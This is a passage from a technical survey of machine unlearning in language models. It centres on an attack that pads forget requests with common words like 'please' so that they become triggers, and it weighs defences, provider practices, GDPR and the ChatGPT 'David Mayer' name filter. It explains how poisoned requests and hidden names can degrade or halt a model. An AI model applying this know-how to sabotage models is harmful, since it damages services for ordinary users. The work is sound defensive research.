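Here $\eta$ is the variance of the disturbance from the word, $\nu$ is the variance of the added noise, and $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients of the loss with respect to the representation, without and with the word. If the two variances are equal and the two gradients have the same length, $P$ is about 0.35. Making the added noise four times as large raises $P$ to 0.42. The guarantee is weak because $P$ can't exceed one half however strong the noise is, although the formula doesn't count cases where the noise only reduces the harm.

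The measured results are better than one might expect from the formula. The test again used Zephyr-7B and the altered MMLU questions, on which the original model scored 59.8 per cent. "Squared difference" is a retain term that, like a KL penalty, keeps the model close to the original.

| Unlearning method | Retain term | Ordinary MMLU, no noise | Altered MMLU, no noise | Altered MMLU, with noise |
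|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Squared difference | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| NPO | KL penalty | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |
| NPO | Squared difference | 56.2% | 43.2% | 46.3% |
| SimNPO | KL penalty | 55.9% | 33.3% | 41.9% |
| SimNPO | Squared difference | 55.9% | 31.2% | 52.5% |
| Preference optimisation | KL penalty | 53.7% | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Preference optimisation | Squared difference | 53.5% | 24.9% | 56.0% |

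Noise helped in every row, by between 3 and 31 points. Accuracy on the hazardous questions rose by at most 3.3 points, so the unlearning remained nearly as effective. Weight decay, an existing technique that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each step, did better than noise for SimNPO with a KL penalty (45.4 per cent against 41.9) but made NPO with either retain term worse.

The method has two known drawbacks. Too much noise lowers accuracy again, and the models relearned the hazardous material faster when trained on samples of it.

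Nobody has tested noise against a poisoned request. The trigger in these experiments was a word that belonged to the forgotten subject, not one planted in the forget set. The method also assumes that the disturbance has no preferred direction. The earlier study of representations found that questions about forgotten authors moved towards the same region. If "please" does this to every prompt, random noise may protect less well than it did here.

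### Restricting updates to spare directions

Another approach replaces the retain term with a restriction on what unlearning can change. Wang and colleagues insert a small matrix after several middle layers of the model and leave the original parameters unchanged. The matrix initially has no effect. Unlearning alters it by $\Delta U$, which changes a representation $h$ by $\Delta U\,h$.

To spare retained knowledge, they collect the representations of all the retained words as the columns of a matrix $H_R$. They look for directions in which these representations have almost no length, which are the eigenvectors of $H_RH_R^{\top}$ with eigenvalues below a small threshold $\gamma$. A matrix $N$ then projects every update onto those directions, so that

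$$\lVert(\Delta U N)H_R\rVert\le\sqrt{\gamma}\;\lVert\Delta U N\rVert$$

Wang and colleagues calculate the update directly rather than through repeated gradient steps. The update pushes representations of the forget set away from those that make the original answer likely, but it can change representations of the retained data only slightly.

Suppose the trigger is "please" and representations have three directions: one for general wording, one for the forgotten author and one for "please". The retained questions don't contain "please", so they are all $(1,0,0)$ and the restriction protects only the first direction. A polite question about the forgotten author is $(1,1,1)$, so unlearning can change how the model responds to both the author and "please". A polite question about anything else is $(1,0,1)$, so changes along the third direction damage the model's response to it too. If the retain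 set also contained polite questions, the third direction would be protected and unlearning could change only the response to the author. A word that is rare in the retain set could still fall below the threshold and be left unprotected.

On TOFU, the method preserved more of the knowledge meant to be retained than competing methods did. These are the scores for Llama-2-7B after a request to erase 5 per cent of the authors.

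| Model | Model utility | ROUGE-L, forgotten authors | ROUGE-L, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.634 | 0.973 | 0.982 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.561 | 0.398 | 0.980 |
| GD | 0.528 | 0.630 | 0.756 |
| NPO | 0.533 | 0.579 | 0.654 |
| Restricted updates | 0.579 | 0.482 | 0.889 |

Without the projection, model utility and the score on retained authors both dropped substantially on Phi-1.5. Both scores held up when Wang and colleagues moderately reduced the general text in the retain set, but declined when very little remained.

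Results on hazardous knowledge were less consistent. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.5 to 37.0 per cent, but its MMLU score also fell, from 60.8 to 48.7. With Yi-34B, a larger model, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 75.3 to 45.2 per cent, while the MMLU score fell by only 1.6 points. Wang and colleagues did not test a poisoned request or measure trigger utility, so the protection against "please" in the example is only a prediction.

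### Putting common words into the retain set

The simplest remedy would be to include the request's common words in the retain set. Nobody appears to have tested this against the attack, so the only support for it is reasoning and one related experiment.

In the attack on 10 per cent of TOFU, about 132 of the 400 forget questions contained "please". If the provider added "please" to 132 of 400 retained questions, the word would no longer distinguish the two sets, and at the first step the two losses would push the model's reaction to it equally hard in opposite directions.

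That balance may not last under GA. In the one-word example, the push on a prediction with probability $p$ was proportional to $1-p$. If each answer behaves like one such prediction and all of them start at 0.9, GA pushes harder on the forget answers as they become less likely, while the push from retained answers still at 0.9 stays as weak as before. The table shows how many polite retained questions are needed to cancel one polite forget question.

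| Probability of the forget answer | Retained questions needed under GA | Retained questions needed under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

In practice, fewer retained examples would be enough, because the retain loss produces larger gradients once the model gets worse at the retained answers. Still, using equal numbers of retain and forget examples looks safer with NPO, whose forget gradient shrinks as the model forgets, than with GD, which has the same forget loss as GA. A provider using GD might need a higher weight on the retain loss as well as retained examples that contain the common words.

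In a related experiment, Peleg and colleagues built two training sets for unlearning the Challenger disaster. In the narrow one, the word "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set. The broader one added retained questions that used the word in other senses, and others that copied the form of the forget questions. The table shows average accuracy on separate retained questions, on which the original model scored 51.1 per cent.

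| Method | Narrow training set | Broader training set |
|---|---|---|
| GD | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| RMU | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 47.1% | 50.5% |

GD recovered most of what it had lost. NPO didn't improve on this measure, although it forgot the disaster much more thoroughly with the broader set. The comparison can't isolate the effect of shared words, because the broader set also included new questions about the shuttle itself and more varied forget questions.

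JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, is an exception. Even with the narrow set, it lost no accuracy on questions that used "Challenger" in another sense or that copied the form of the forget questions. It keeps the model's outputs on retained text close to the original's, and it rescales the forget loss so that its gradient doesn't overwhelm that of the retain loss. This addresses the imbalance in the table of pushes and suggests that a missing word need not become a trigger. However, Peleg and colleagues tuned the method on this same topic, and their tests included no attacker.

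The retained text may also need to match the request's capitalisation. After RMU, "Challenger" always set off the failure in their experiment, while "challenger" never did. A retain set full of "please" in the middle of sentences might therefore leave "Please" at the start of a question unprotected. The whole phrase may matter too, so the provider would do better to copy complete openings such as "Could you please tell me" from the request onto retained questions than to scatter single words. Choosing what to copy is much harder for a long document. Joining whole forget prompts to retained questions, as Scope-aware Unlearning does, avoids that choice, but no one has compared the two approaches on the same poisoned request.

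## Screening requests and choosing what to unlearn

Before updating the model, a provider can also reject suspicious text, unlearn only part of what it receives, or substitute its own text. Ren and colleagues tested one such defence against their common-word attack, and it restored only about a third of the lost trigger utility on LLaMA and a quarter on Mistral. If a provider ignores the submitted text altogether, an attacker cannot insert common words such as "please" into the forget set, but forget sets that providers build themselves can also damage a model.

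### Removing unusual examples

Defences against planted training data often look for examples that the model predicts badly. Ren and colleagues adapted this idea by discarding the third of the forget set with the highest loss, a share equal to that of the questions they had rewritten, and unlearning the rest. The table gives trigger utility, averaged over GD, NPO and IDK, after a request to erase 10 per cent of TOFU.

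| Model | Honest request | Poisoned request | Poisoned request, high-loss examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.637 | 0.180 | 0.336 |
| Mistral | 0.466 | 0.087 | 0.181 |

Scope-aware Unlearning, which doesn't filter the request, reached 0.671 and 0.262.

The filter probably failed because the rewritten questions were not unusual. In TOFU, the loss covers only the answers, and the attack adds words only to the questions. Before unlearning, LLaMA scored 0.977 on retained questions that contained "please" and 0.992 on the same questions without it, so the two kinds probably had similar losses. A filter that removed both kinds at the same rate would discard about 44 of the 132 polite questions and 89 of the 268 others, and a third of the remaining questions would still be polite.

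Even the partial recovery may have come mostly from shrinking the request rather than from detection. Smaller poisoned requests did less damage in the original attack, with an average trigger utility of 0.381 on LLaMA when the request covered 5 per cent of the authors. The filter left about 6.7 per cent of the material. Linear interpolation between the results for 5 and 10 per cent gives 0.314 at that size for LLaMA and 0.166 for Mistral, close to the 0.336 and 0.181 measured after filtering. Discarding a third of the questions at random might have worked almost as well.

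Removing high-loss examples should work better against padding with invented facts, which models usually predict poorly. It might also catch the strings of odd tokens that optimised attacks produce. Skipping a fact that the model never learned does little harm.

For common words, a simple word count looks more promising. If a third of the forget questions contain "please" and none of the retained questions do, the count would show the imbalance. It would also flag many honest requests, but the provider could respond by adding the word to the retained questions, without judging the sender's motives. Ren and colleagues did not test this, and an attacker could make the padding harder to detect by spreading it over many different phrases.

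### Comparing submissions with the training data

Huang and colleagues tested a different check on pictures, in which the provider stores a compact fingerprint of each training picture and rejects any submission too far from all of them. For the fingerprints, they tried four kinds of image hash (short codes that similar pictures share) and one kind of embedding. An honest person may not have an exact copy of the original, so the researchers also required the check to accept 100 CIFAR-10 pictures saved as JPEGs of varying quality.

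When the attacker could change the pictures freely, most of the fingerprints distinguished hostile pictures from honest copies fairly well, scoring above 0.7 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the attacker kept the changes small, the scores often fell well below 0.5, because the hostile pictures were closer to the originals than the honest JPEG copies were. Any threshold loose enough to accept the honest copies would then also accept the hostile pictures, and the smaller changes weakened the attack only a little. The embedding worked very well against unrestricted changes but was the weakest check against small ones. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel with the full stored originals did not solve the problem either.

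The same conflict would arise with text. Someone who retypes a letter and makes three mistakes in a sentence has changed that sentence more than an attacker who adds "Then" to the start of it. A provider could insist on an exact match, but it would turn away people who have only a scan, a translation or their own summary of what they want erased.

A provider without its training data could only try to infer from the model's behaviour whether a text was in that data, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which such methods did little better than chance on the pretraining data of language models. Confirming that a text was in the training data also wouldn't show that it is safe to unlearn, because a genuine document can be full of stock phrases.

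### Skipping text that resembles earlier requests

Xu and colleagues' filter detects repetition rather than malice, so that shared wording is not penalised again and again. It splits each new request into fixed-size chunks and compares each chunk's embedding with those of all the text erased so far. It passes any chunk that does not closely resemble the erased text.

Similar wording can still contain a new secret, as in "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob", so similar chunks get a second test. The filter calculates the model's loss on the whole request with and without the chunk $x$:

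$$\Delta L=\left|L_{\text{with }x}-L_{\text{without }x}\right|$$

If the difference exceeds a threshold, the provider unlearns the chunk anyway. Otherwise it discards the chunk as redundant.

After 60 requests in the long sequences on Llama-3-8B, the filter raised retain utility from 0.76 to 0.88 and forget degree from 0.65 to 0.90. Forget degree measures how closely the model matches one that never saw the erased items. By 300 requests, the gain in forget degree had shrunk to 0.07. GPT-4o rated the sensitivity of the discarded text at 1.5 to 2 out of 5 on average, and the discarded words were mostly neutral, such as "description" and "context".

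The second test may depend on the length of the request. Suppose the loss is an average over chunks, and a chunk with a new secret has a loss of 3 while every other chunk has a loss of 1. Removing the secret lowers the average from 1.5 to 1 in a request of four chunks, but only from 1.02 to 1 in a request of 100. With a threshold of 0.1, the provider would erase the secret from the short request but miss it in the long one.

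Xu and colleagues did not include a padded forget set in their main experiments. Their filter would probably accept the first padded request, because it compares new text only with earlier requests, not with other text in the same request. It could help against a phrase that an attacker spreads over many accounts, but only when the phrase fills most of a chunk. If the chunk also contains a new name, the filter may keep the whole chunk, including the phrase.

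The filter also needs a permanent record of what people have asked the service to erase, or at least embeddings of it, which is awkward for a service meant to delete data.

### Choosing which words to unlearn

A provider could penalise only the words that carry the information, instead of accepting or rejecting whole passages. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* tests two ways of choosing these words. The first hides each word of an answer in turn and has DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in blanks, predict it from the question and the rest of the answer. This method treats the words DistilBERT predicts correctly as general and the rest as unwanted.

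The second way is to ask ChatGPT directly for the unwanted words. In the TOFU answer "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait", DistilBERT's guesses marked "was born in" as general and both the name and the city as unwanted. ChatGPT marked only the place as unwanted. ChatGPT's choices gave a better balance between forgetting and utility on TOFU.

Choosing which words to unlearn was not enough on its own to preserve the model's utility. When the researchers unlearned 5 per cent of TOFU with ordinary NPO, model utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. When they applied NPO only to the words ChatGPT had chosen, the model still lost 74 per cent of its utility. It also became worse at predicting the general words, although the loss function no longer penalised them. One would expect this if the two groups of words share parameters.

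The full method therefore adds ordinary training on the general words and changes how it suppresses the unwanted ones. Let $z_\theta$ be the average raw score that the model gives the unwanted words, $z_{\text{ref}}$ the same average in the original model, and $\bar y$ the general words. The loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\beta(z_{\text{ref}}-z_\theta)\big)-\log\pi_\theta(\bar y\mid x)\right]$$

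The first term lowers the raw scores of the unwanted words, and its effect weakens as those scores fall, much as in NPO. NPO works on probabilities, so it can also suppress a word by raising the scores of other words, which disturbs the model's other predictions. The first term acts directly only on the scores of the unwanted words. The second term preserves the model's ability to write the rest of the answer.

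With both terms, the model kept more than 85 per cent of its utility after unlearning 1 or 5 per cent of the authors, and 70 per cent after unlearning 10 per cent. Results were worse on long prose. The table shows scores on MUSE, the benchmark of news and books, for knowledge that the model should have kept. DistilBERT chose the words for MUSE because a single example from the books runs to about 175,000 words, too long for ChatGPT to process.

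| Method | News, no retain set | News, with retain set | Books, no retain set | Books, with retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 54.6 | 54.6 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| GA | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 42.4 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 45.8 | 1.2 | 52.7 |
| Word selection | 0.0 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 42.1 |

Without a retain set, word selection lost all of this knowledge, as GA and NPO did. With a retain set, it did much better than NPO on the books but worse than SimNPO on both collections. However, SimNPO left somewhat more of the news text memorised word for word (a score of 35.3 against 29.4).

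The paper does not test a poisoned request, and there is clear reason to doubt that the method would stop the attack on TOFU, because it chooses words only in the answers, whereas Ren and colleagues put "please" in the questions. The model would still learn to suppress "Kuwait City" after a question containing "please", so the word could still do harm as context. Training on the general words might weaken the link between "please" and suppression, because it makes the model write part of a normal answer after the same question. In prose, the method could stop penalising "Then" as output, but "Then" would still come before every unwanted word in its sentence.

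Choosing words by how predictable they are can also fail when a common word appears in an unexpected position. The word is hard to guess there, so DistilBERT would mark it as unwanted and the provider would penalise it. An attacker could exploit this by writing slightly odd sentences.

Ren and colleagues considered removing common words from the request but decided against it. They argue that these words are too closely tied to the rest of the sentence, and that it is often unclear which words count as common. In "born in 1988", for example, the year may be private information or an ordinary date.

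A provider could instead have a language model reword the whole request. In earlier tests with RMU, a reworded forget set erased hazardous knowledge about as well as the original. Rewording might remove an inserted phrase, but language models also tend to repeat certain phrases. If the model began every question the same way, it would add new padding to the request.

### Unlearning the provider's own copy

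A provider that still holds its training data can use the submitted text as a search query. Huang and colleagues propose this for images, where the provider finds the stored training images closest to the submitted ones and unlearns those instead. Small changes to the submitted pixels then don't affect the unlearning, because the model is never trained on the altered images.

The same approach should also prevent the attack on TOFU. If the provider looked up its stored copy of the question, which lacks "Could you please tell me", and unlearned that copy, the result would be the same as after an honest request. This only works if the stored copy has no padding. Someone could publish a padded page before the provider collected its training data and later request the page's removal, and the provider would then unlearn the padding too.

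The requester still chooses which genuine items to erase. In Huang and colleagues' test of random selections, erasing the worst selection of ten genuine pictures left an error of 30.9 per cent instead of the usual 3.8, and an authenticity check would not have stopped that request. GA was vulnerable to this mainly when the request was small, while exact unlearning, which retrains the model without the requested items, was more sensitive to the choice when the request was large.

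An outsider would have some difficulty exploiting this. The worst selection was one in 3,000, and finding it took trial runs of the unlearning, which an attacker would have to do on a similar model. The attacker would also need a plausible claim to all ten items.

A stored text copy of a much-quoted song or book still contains the passages it shares with other texts. Searching for more copies would bring in unrelated text, as it did in the CleanSlate experiments.

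### Building the forget set from a name

The requester could instead submit only a name, and the provider could question the model to find out what it knows. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li and colleagues allow a name or a short description, such as "Taylor Swift is a renowned American singer-songwriter". They ask the model ten times for short statements about the person and extract the people, places, dates and other items it mentions. For an item $v$, the score is the share of the $N$ replies that mention it:

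$$s(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[v\text{ appears in reply }i]$$

For the celebrities in RWKU, the method keeps items that appear in at least two of the ten replies, then prompts the model to explain how each one relates to the person. The answers add more items, and the links between them form a graph of what the model associates with the person. Random walks that favour stronger links select pairs of connected items from the graph. The model turns each pair into a statement and then into a question whose answer is the person's name, such as "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?" A second set of questions, about related people, can serve as data to retain.

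The table shows average results for eight celebrities from RWKU on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Lower scores are better on the target, and higher scores are better on everything else. TriviaQA tests general factual knowledge.

| Method | Source of forget set | Target | Related subjects | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.424 | 0.406 |
| GA | Benchmark | 0.596 | 0.638 | 0.397 | 0.368 |
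| GA | Memory graph | 0.537 | 0.638 | 0.413 | 0.296 |
| NPO | Benchmark | 0.640 | 0.651 | 0.414 | 0.405 |
| NPO | Memory graph | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.412 | 0.166 |
| GD | Benchmark | 0.526 | 0.645 | 0.398 | 0.371 |
| GD | Memory graph | 0.486 | 0.584 | 0.416 | 0.247 |

The graph made forgetting more thorough with all three methods, but it also lowered TriviaQA scores more. With NPO, the TriviaQA score fell from 0.406 to 0.166 while MMLU hardly changed, so a provider who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage. A forget set that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia lowered the TriviaQA score with NPO to a similar level (0.153), which suggests that having the target model write the questions was not the main cause.

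More thorough forgetting may explain part of the loss. The question format may also contribute, since the forget set consists of short factual questions much like those in TriviaQA. Peleg and colleagues found that unlearning can damage unrelated questions with the same structure as the forget questions. If that happened here, the provider's question format acted as padding.

Results on TOFU raise the same concern. After GA with the memory graph, Llama-2-7B-Chat still scored 0.450 on the authors it was meant to forget, compared with 0.071 after GA with the benchmark's own set. Yet its combined score on real authors fell from 0.167 to 0.005 with the graph, compared with 0.192 after unlearning with the benchmark's set. Overall model utility was still higher with the graph (0.516 against 0.331), mainly because the model kept more information about the invented authors it was meant to retain.

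The graph can also miss private details. For Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, it included his birthplace, birth year, genre, prize and several of his books, but not his parents' occupations. It also included books that do not exist. Building the graph is slow, taking roughly 880 model queries for each celebrity and 140 for each invented author.

Kim and colleagues use a similar approach with more checks. They prompt the model five times for information about a given name. They then use GPT-4o to split the responses into single facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "authored" and a book. If an object has details of its own, such as the book's year of publication, they prompt the model for those too, and stop if the response is "UNKNOWN".

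They then turn each fact into a question and have the model answer it five times. Another model estimates the probability that each answer contradicts the original fact, and they discard the fact if the average is 0.7 or more.

The next table gives ROUGE-L recall after a request to erase 10 per cent of TOFU from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model scored about 0.98 on both groups of authors before unlearning. "Free recall" prompts a language model for facts as questions and answers, without further structure, and "RWKU-style" uses the RWKU benchmark's method of questioning the model.

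| Forget set | GA, forgotten | GA, retained | GD, forgotten | GD, retained | NPO, forgotten | NPO, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU's own | 0.542 | 0.566 | 0.518 | 0.655 | 0.519 | 0.540 |
| Free recall | 0.837 | 0.784 | 0.860 | 0.882 | 0.632 | 0.460 |
| RWKU-style | 0.592 | 0.380 | 0.578 | 0.599 | 0.606 | 0.612 |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.374 | 0.847 | 0.497 | 0.833 | 0.488 | 0.620 |

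With all three methods, their forget set led to lower scores on the forgotten authors and higher scores on the retained ones than TOFU's own set did. The results were less favourable when forgetting was measured by the model's probability for the correct answers. After GA, this probability was 0.372 on the forgotten authors with their set and 0.303 with TOFU's.

A provider that chooses what to unlearn for the requester can also choose too much. More than half of the facts in Kim and colleagues' set were absent from TOFU's own forget set, and the share was even higher for free recall. A model asked about an obscure person tends to invent details, so the provider may try to erase details that the model never learned. An attacker could encourage this by naming people the model knows almost nothing about.

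When Li and colleagues varied the share of correct statements in the forget set from 0 to 100 per cent, the results after GA hardly changed. This need not contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that facts the model never learned do more harm. A model can repeat a false statement consistently, and the statement then behaves like learned text. Kim and colleagues keep such statements in the forget set because users would otherwise keep seeing them. The harmful additions would be details that the model makes up differently each time, and their consistency check should mostly remove these.

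Building the set from a name works better for facts about people than for copyrighted text. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that long narratives would need a different approach, and a list of facts about a song would do little to stop a model from reciting its lyrics. Using GPT-4o, as they did, would also send a person's private details to another company's model, though two smaller open models structured the facts about as well.

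Li and colleagues did not test their design against the common-word attack, and Kim and colleagues' main experiments include no poisoned request either. If a request contains only a name, an attacker has no sentence in which to put "please". A free-text description would again give the attacker a little room to add common words if the provider copied its wording into the questions. An attacker could still choose whose name to submit, and erasing a person or place that the model associates with many others could do widespread damage. The earlier attack that used Wikidata to select ordinary people, places and things worked in much the same way.

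## How deployed services handle erasure requests

The common-word attack works only if a service trains its model on text that a requester supplied. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all accept requests about personal data, but their public guidance on those requests doesn't describe such training. It mostly covers what appears in a chatbot's replies and, in some cases, leaving data out of future models. As of late 2026, there is therefore no public evidence that the major chatbots are open to this attack. They may still be vulnerable, because a company could train on requesters' text without disclosing it. In 2024, Huang and colleagues treated wide deployment of unlearning as a future prospect, and nothing in the companies' guidance suggests that this has changed.

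### Keeping details out of replies

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes the most detailed procedure. Anyone, with or without an account, can ask OpenAI to stop certain personal details from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. The request form asks for the details, links to the chats that showed them, reasons for removal, and proof of identity such as a government-issued ID. In weighing each case, OpenAI considers, among other things, whether the person has a public role, how old and sensitive the information is, and whether the public has an interest in it. OpenAI does not investigate disputed facts, so the requester has to supply the evidence.

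OpenAI doesn't explain how it keeps the details out, and it doesn't mention changing the model. A filter on the replies would fit the description. ChatGPT sometimes searches the web before answering and may repeat an address that the model never learned, which a filter would catch but unlearning cannot prevent.

OpenAI's form has no field for a document to unlearn. Someone could fill the box for reasons with a common word such as "please", but this text would affect the model only if OpenAI trained on it.

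Anthropic asks for similar evidence, including the prompt and the reply that contained the personal data. It does not link personal data in its training material to particular people, which limits its ability to find a given person's data. It mentions techniques that make its model, Claude, less likely to reproduce training data, and in a separate notice on model training it gives the example of removing repeated passages before training. In that notice, Anthropic also promises a reasonable effort to correct false personal details in Claude's output, but warns that the complexity of language models may make a correction impossible. This warning suggests that Anthropic may not be able to reliably edit single facts out of a model.

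According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, people may be able to object to Google's use of their data or ask the company to correct inaccurate data in replies from its chatbot, Gemini. They can do so through the help centre or a "Report legal issue" option below a reply. Google does not explain in the notice what it changes when it accepts a request.

Google also says it honours removal requests from owners of intellectual property. Its general policy, set out in *Report content for legal reasons*, is to comply with notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law under which online services take down infringing material after a complaint. Such a notice identifies a work and the place where the infringing copy appears. If Google unlearned a song in response, it would still have to assemble the forget set itself, and would face the problems found in the CleanSlate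 experiments. The procedures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described here concern personal data, so they don't show how those companies treat songs or books.

### Leaving data out of future models

Meta mainly offers to stop using a person's data from now on. It says in *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe* that people can object through a form. According to a copy of that form, Meta then stops using their public posts and their conversations with its AI features to develop future generative models. It may still use a photograph of them that somebody else shares publicly, or a caption that mentions them.

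Meta offers less for data from outside its own products. Saltman, in *Stop Meta AI From Using Your Facebook Data*, reports that the relevant form accepts only one complaint, that personal information has appeared in a reply from a Meta model. He quotes Meta as saying that it gives people no means to "access, download, correct or delete" the third-party data that it may use for AI. (Saltman was writing for Redact, which offers a tool for deleting old social media posts, so the article also promotes a product.)

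Website owners can also block OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes filtering out sites that compile personal information and removing duplicate content before training.

Leaving a padded document out of the next training run should do almost no harm, because the new model still learns "please" from many other documents. In effect this is exact unlearning, postponed until the company trains a new model. The drawbacks fall on the requester, because the current model keeps whatever it learned from the document, and other copies may still enter the next training set.

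Text from outsiders does reach training through user feedback. Anthropic lists it among its training sources, and Google uses it, along with human-reviewed chats, to improve its models. If a company used replies that users had reported as the rejected answers in preference tuning, the model could become less likely to use the common words in them, much as happens with NPO. Neither company describes using reports this way. The risk would probably be smaller than with NPO, because the preferred answer in each pair would contain many of the same common words.

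### What European law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase personal data about them. The right applies only in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. The article also has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims.

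For training data, the most relevant ground for erasure is usually objection. OpenAI, Google and Meta justify at least part of their use of personal data by "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires no consent but lets people object. If someone objects and the company has no overriding reason to continue, Article 17 of the GDPR requires it to erase the data.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure of their personal data, not the ordinary words around it, and doesn't prescribe a technical method. A provider that did unlearn on request could therefore train on only the target words in the letter about Ilse Varnhagen, and it would have a good argument that it had complied.

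Under Article 12, organisations normally have one month to respond to a request and can take up to two more if requests are complex or numerous. That leaves a provider time to process requests in monthly batches. An organisation with reasonable doubts about who sent a request can ask for more information to confirm the person's identity. It can also refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, in particular repetitive ones, or charge a reasonable fee for them, but it has to demonstrate that they are manifestly unfounded or excessive.

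These rules would help more against a flood of requests than against padding. Identity checks make it hard to send hundreds of requests under invented names, and a provider could refuse a person who kept sending the same request. But a single polite letter from a real person about real data would not appear unfounded or excessive, and checking the sender's identity would not show how the letter's wording would affect a model.

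Under Article 11, if an organisation can demonstrate that it cannot tell which of its data belongs to whom, the right to erasure does not apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. Anthropic and Meta both say they do not link the relevant training data to individuals, so this rule may matter a good deal to them.

The GDPR's text doesn't settle whether a trained model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the regulation, addressed the question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities have to judge case by case how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model.

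The opinion also covers companies that trained a model on personal data without a legal basis. Authorities can respond with measures such as fines and temporary limits on processing, and the people concerned can request erasure under Article 17 (Velli, 2024). According to a legal summary published by Mondaq, authorities can also order erasure themselves, either of part of the training data or, if that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, of the whole dataset or even the model. Deleting a dataset does not change the trained model, while a deleted model has to be replaced by training a new one. Neither requires the provider to run gradient ascent on text from a requester.

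In *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, Malta's Information and Data Protection Commissioner warned users that companies cannot ordinarily "unlearn" data once they have trained on it, and that this may conflict with Article 17. If regulators required companies to remove data from the model itself, companies would have a strong reason to adopt approximate unlearning, and the attack would matter much more than it does now.

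### The "David Mayer" filter

A measure similar to erasure has disrupted ordinary use of a chatbot. In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It showed an error message and ended the conversation, whatever the subject. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

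Ars Technica traced the failures to a hard-coded filter that checked the model's output before it reached the user. No unlearning was involved, and the models could still write the names when developers used OpenAI's programming interface.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The Guardian that ChatGPT had blocked Mayer's name because one of the company's tools "mistakenly flagged" it. The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* reported that the tool had flagged the name for privacy protection. OpenAI lifted that block in early December but left the other five names blocked. It would not discuss individual cases, saying only that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy.

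The reasons for blocking the other names are only partly known. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had in fact exposed the misconduct. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, which Ars Technica suggests may have been the first such block. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the GDPR to delete ChatGPT's data on him. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that OpenAI responded by blocking his name, which would make the block a direct result of an erasure request, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Complaints do not explain the whole list, since Zittrain said he had never asked for a block, and the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, worked normally.

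The Mayer block affected everyone named David Mayer and everyone who needed to write the name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. The New York Times recalled a theatre professor of that name who had already suffered from a similar error. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used the name as an alias, and the professor's family said this had disrupted his travel and frozen his financial transactions. OpenAI would not say whether his case was related to the block.

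Outsiders could also set off the filter on purpose. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint lettering in a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could add a blocked name to its text to keep ChatGPT from reading the page. In both cases the user might not know why the conversation had ended.

The incident resembles the common-word attack in that a short string made the system fail on unrelated tasks, and a measure apparently meant to protect one person affected many others. It shows that a large provider can release an overly broad privacy measure and learn of the problem from its users. It is not evidence that unlearning creates such triggers, because the filter matched names by design and left the model unchanged. It also differs from the attack in that no one had to pad a request.

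A provider could also find and repair a failure triggered by "please" more easily than one triggered by "David Mayer". If one prompt in a million contained "David Mayer", a random sample of 10,000 prompts would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including the name. If 5 per cent of prompts contained "please", a sample of the same size would include about 500 such prompts, so a provider that monitored real conversations should notice the failure quickly, even if its benchmarks missed it.

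A trigger created by unlearning would be harder to fix than a filter. OpenAI could restore "David Mayer" by changing its filter, but the trigger would be in the model's parameters and would also affect developers who used the model through the programming interface. The provider could go back to a copy saved before the update, but it would then have to repeat every legitimate erasure made since. It could also try further training, but this did not improve the models that Ren and colleagues had attacked through NPO.
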